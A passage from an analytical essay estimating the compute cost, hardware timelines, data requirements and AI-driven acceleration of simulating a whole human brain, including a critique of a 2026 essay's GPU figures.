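Cloud companies rent H100s for about $2 an hour. At that rate, simulating five seconds would cost about $1,300 with point neurons ($270 per second) and about $2,400 with five-compartment neurons ($480 per second). With cell chemistry, it would cost $4 billion. A rate of $3 an hour would raise all these prices by half.

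The actual bill would be much larger, because the model has to fit in memory. Simulating point neurons would require renting 20,000 H100s at once, even though they would finish the five seconds in about two minutes. Loading a real person's wiring at 1 terabyte per second would add 27 minutes, during which the idle GPUs would cost about $18,000, or 13 times as much as the simulation itself. For the five-compartment model, loading would take 47 minutes and cost about $54,000.

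If the provider charges for at least an hour, the point-neuron run costs $40,000 and the five-compartment run $70,000. The price per simulated second then depends mainly on how long the simulation runs. If the point-neuron run stops after five simulated seconds, each one costs $8,000. Running it for the full hour would produce about 84 simulated seconds at less than $500 each.

A 2026 online essay gives a much lower price. It estimates that a human brain emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times real time. Its brain model is similar to the five-compartment one here but adds long-term learning. The essay's central case, 20,000 H100s at $40,000 an hour, comes to $11 per simulated second in real time, compared with $480 above. The author relied on an AI model for the rough calculations, so they need checking.

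The estimate of about 44,000 GPUs is fairly sound, since it comes from dividing the required 3.5 petabytes of memory by each GPU's 80 gigabytes. The lower figures of 10,000 and 20,000 depend on the modeller being able to delete many of the weakest synapses, which the essay notes nobody has tested on a detailed brain model.

The essay overestimates the speed. It gives each GPU 4.3 million neurons and calculates that one 0.1-millisecond step takes 11 microseconds, which assumes the GPU runs at its 16-bit peak. Running at five times real time leaves 20 microseconds per step, so the GPUs would have to sustain 57% of their peak. At 1% of peak, a step would take 1.1 milliseconds, the emulation would run 11 times slower than real time, and the price would rise from $11 to about $130 per simulated second. Most of the remaining gap arises because the essay counts about half as many operations per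 neuron and uses a 16-bit peak twice as high as the 64-bit one.

Communication would also slow the simulation. Synchronising 20,000 GPUs takes at least 15 rounds of messages, or 16 microseconds at LineShine's latency. Adding 11 microseconds of arithmetic brings the total to at least 27, which exceeds the 20 available unless delays between neurons let the GPUs exchange spikes less often.

The essay also counts one saving twice. It halves the number of operations because 16-bit arithmetic is faster, then divides by the GPU's 16-bit speed, which already includes that gain. Shorter numbers make each operation faster but don't reduce the number of operations. Correcting the error raises the GPUs needed for arithmetic from about 5,000 to 10,000, but this doesn't change the essay's result because memory already requires at least that many.

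### When computers will be large enough

For a slow run with simple neurons, they already are, as CerebroSim showed. By the estimates above, LineShine could also run five-compartment neurons.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap extrapolated computer prices to predict when a $1 million machine could simulate the brain at each level of detail. It predicted 2019 for spiking neurons (10^18 FLOP/s), 2033 for ion channels and 2044 for cell chemistry. The largest supercomputers passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a machine at $600 million. At that price, El Capitan's peak speed works out to about 4.7 petaFLOP/s per million dollars, about 1/210 of what the roadmap predicted for 2019.

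A forecast about the size of machines did better. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, the 2019 paper on a third of the human cortex, predicted that the exascale computers of the 2020s would be about 100 times faster than the K computer and would run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. The Fudan team reached 86 billion neurons with only about 13 times K's peak speed, though with too few synapses. CerebroSim reached 10^14 synapses with about 200 times K's peak speed. It is doubtful that either simulation counts as "realistic", since both used randomly chosen connections.

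Real-time simulation is further off. At 1% utilisation, LineShine is 21 times too slow to simulate five-compartment neurons in real time. If simulation speed grew as fast as peak FLOP/s, which has tripled every two years, a machine could be fast enough by about 2032. If it grew only 1.6-fold every two years, as memory bandwidth has, that would take until about 2039.

Memory capacity determines when a simulation of cell chemistry becomes possible. If memory kept growing at the rate it did between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, the largest machines would hold 1,000 petabytes around 2040. If speed kept pace with peak FLOP/s until then, they would still run the simulation about 16,000 times slower than a brain, or about 160 times slower if programmers found a way to update the chemicals 100 times less often.

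### When the data will exist

Even a large enough computer would need a suitable brain model to run. In the summary of their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues identify experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better brain models.

Recording brain activity is the hardest part. By Schons's figures, researchers can now record a million neurons about 20 times per second. Capturing a whole human brain would mean recording 86 billion neurons 200 times per second, which is 860,000 times as much data. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and at that pace it would take 85 years to reach that rate. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that whole-brain recording will ever happen in humans, because no known method can reach every neuron in a living brain. Modellers will have to work out how neurons behave from their shape, connections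 and molecules, which so far is possible only for a few properties. For example, the size of a synapse predicts its strength in a mouse's cortex.

Mapping the wiring looks more achievable but very expensive. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes a complete map of a mouse's connections as within reach and a human one as a more distant goal. For rodents, correcting the computer's tracing errors alone costs about $1,000 per neuron, according to Schons. At that price, correcting a human map would cost $86 trillion. Even with automatic correction, he expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion at current prices for equipment and storage.

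Published forecasts put a human emulation decades away:

- Igarashi, who also led the 2019 cortex simulation, extrapolated trends in supercomputers, cell classification, wiring maps and recordings. Igarashi, in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025), expects cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain later than that.
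- Schons gives the late 2040s and a cost of tens of billions of dollars, if emulations of small animals succeed first. He calls this optimistic, and adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much.
- The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away and would take something like an entire data centre.
- *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, gives a median date of 2125 for the first human emulation, with a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200.

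Igarashi's forecast is consistent with CerebroSim's simulation of a human-sized network in 2026. He wrote that a lack of both computing power and brain measurements had prevented whole-brain simulation by 2024. CerebroSim has since supplied much of the computing power, but not the measurements.

The disagreement between Schons and the survey is larger. The typical neuroscientist surveyed gives a human emulation less than a 10% chance by the late 2040s. Schons's pessimistic dates, from about 2070 to the late 2090s, are closer to the survey's. People who work on emulation probably know more about recent advances in mapping, but they may also have chosen the field because they were hopeful about it. The respondents' median date for emulating even a worm with about 300 neurons was 2045, although researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The slow progress on worms is a good reason to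 take the later human dates seriously.

None of these forecasts is specifically for a five-second simulation. Schons requires an emulation to include lasting changes in the wiring, along with hormones and some non-neuronal cells. This contradicts the 2026 essay, which interprets his forecast as effectively describing a brain with frozen synapses that might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. A five-second run doesn't need long-term learning, the hardest process to measure, so it could come earlier than a full emulation. It would still need a wiring map, realistic neurons and a waking starting state.

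The simulation need not copy a particular person's brain, either. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, without one person's memories or personality. Combining data makes neuron models easier to fit, because laboratories can study each cell type separately. Emulating a particular person would require a complete scan of that person's brain.

### Whether advanced AI would shorten the wait

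The estimated cost and time of mapping a mouse brain have fallen, partly because of AI. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that paying people to check the traced wiring would cost $7 to $21 billion, and that the whole map could take 17 years. Schons now thinks a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google that traces neurons and rejects implausible shapes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it sped up checking 84-fold on high-quality images. The other reasons are new chemical methods that enlarge the tissue and label each neuron with its own combination of proteins.

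Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains and to make detailed simulations and predictive models of neural circuits possible. This would address the problem of inferring what neurons do from how they look, the kind of pattern-finding that AI does well if it has enough examples.

A human brain would need far larger gains. In a small sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. An 84-fold improvement would cut that to 3.6 billion hours, or about 1.8 million people working for a year. AI would have to take over nearly all the checking, and it seems likely to do so well before the 2040s.

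Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole project as much. Laboratories have to fix, slice, stain and image real tissue, and AI can't make the chemical reactions run faster. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes. People would have to build and run these, or an equivalent number of other instruments. The steps also depend on one another, so a delay in one holds up the rest. If physical work makes up half of a 20-year project, the project would still take just over ten years even if everything else were done 100 times faster.

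The 2026 essay argues instead that an AI better than people at all research could produce a human emulation in roughly a year, or six months if everything worked the first time. It accepts the same physical limits as Schons, but assumes that billions of dollars' worth of microscopes and robots would work in parallel. Growing neurons for experiments would still take one to three months per batch, and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse first.

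How much AI shortens the wait therefore depends largely on how fast it can expand laboratories and factories. Better analysis alone could bring the date forward by years, because checking and model fitting are large parts of the work. Cutting decades to a year or two would also require building laboratories and factories on an enormous scale, and someone would have to want a brain emulation enough to pay for it.

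### Why falling AI prices do not carry over

The price of using AI models has fallen quickly, but much of the drop comes from changes that a brain simulation cannot use. AI companies can replace a large model with a smaller one that gives equally good answers, whereas an emulation has to keep the brain's neurons and connections because its purpose is to reproduce them.

AI models also benefit from the 16-bit matrix circuits that have improved fastest, while brain simulations are limited mostly by memory access and message passing. If the price of simulating five seconds of five-compartment neurons fell only as fast as memory bandwidth has grown, it would drop from $2,400 to about $240 in ten years. A forecast based on peak speed would put it at about $10.

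Sharing also lowers the cost of each answer from an AI model, because a company loads the model into memory once and uses it to answer many people at the same time. The cost of a single brain simulation includes all of its 20,000 or more GPUs. Several simulations of the same brain could share one stored copy of the wiring, as long as the synapses did not change. Once the simulations began to learn, each would need its own copy.
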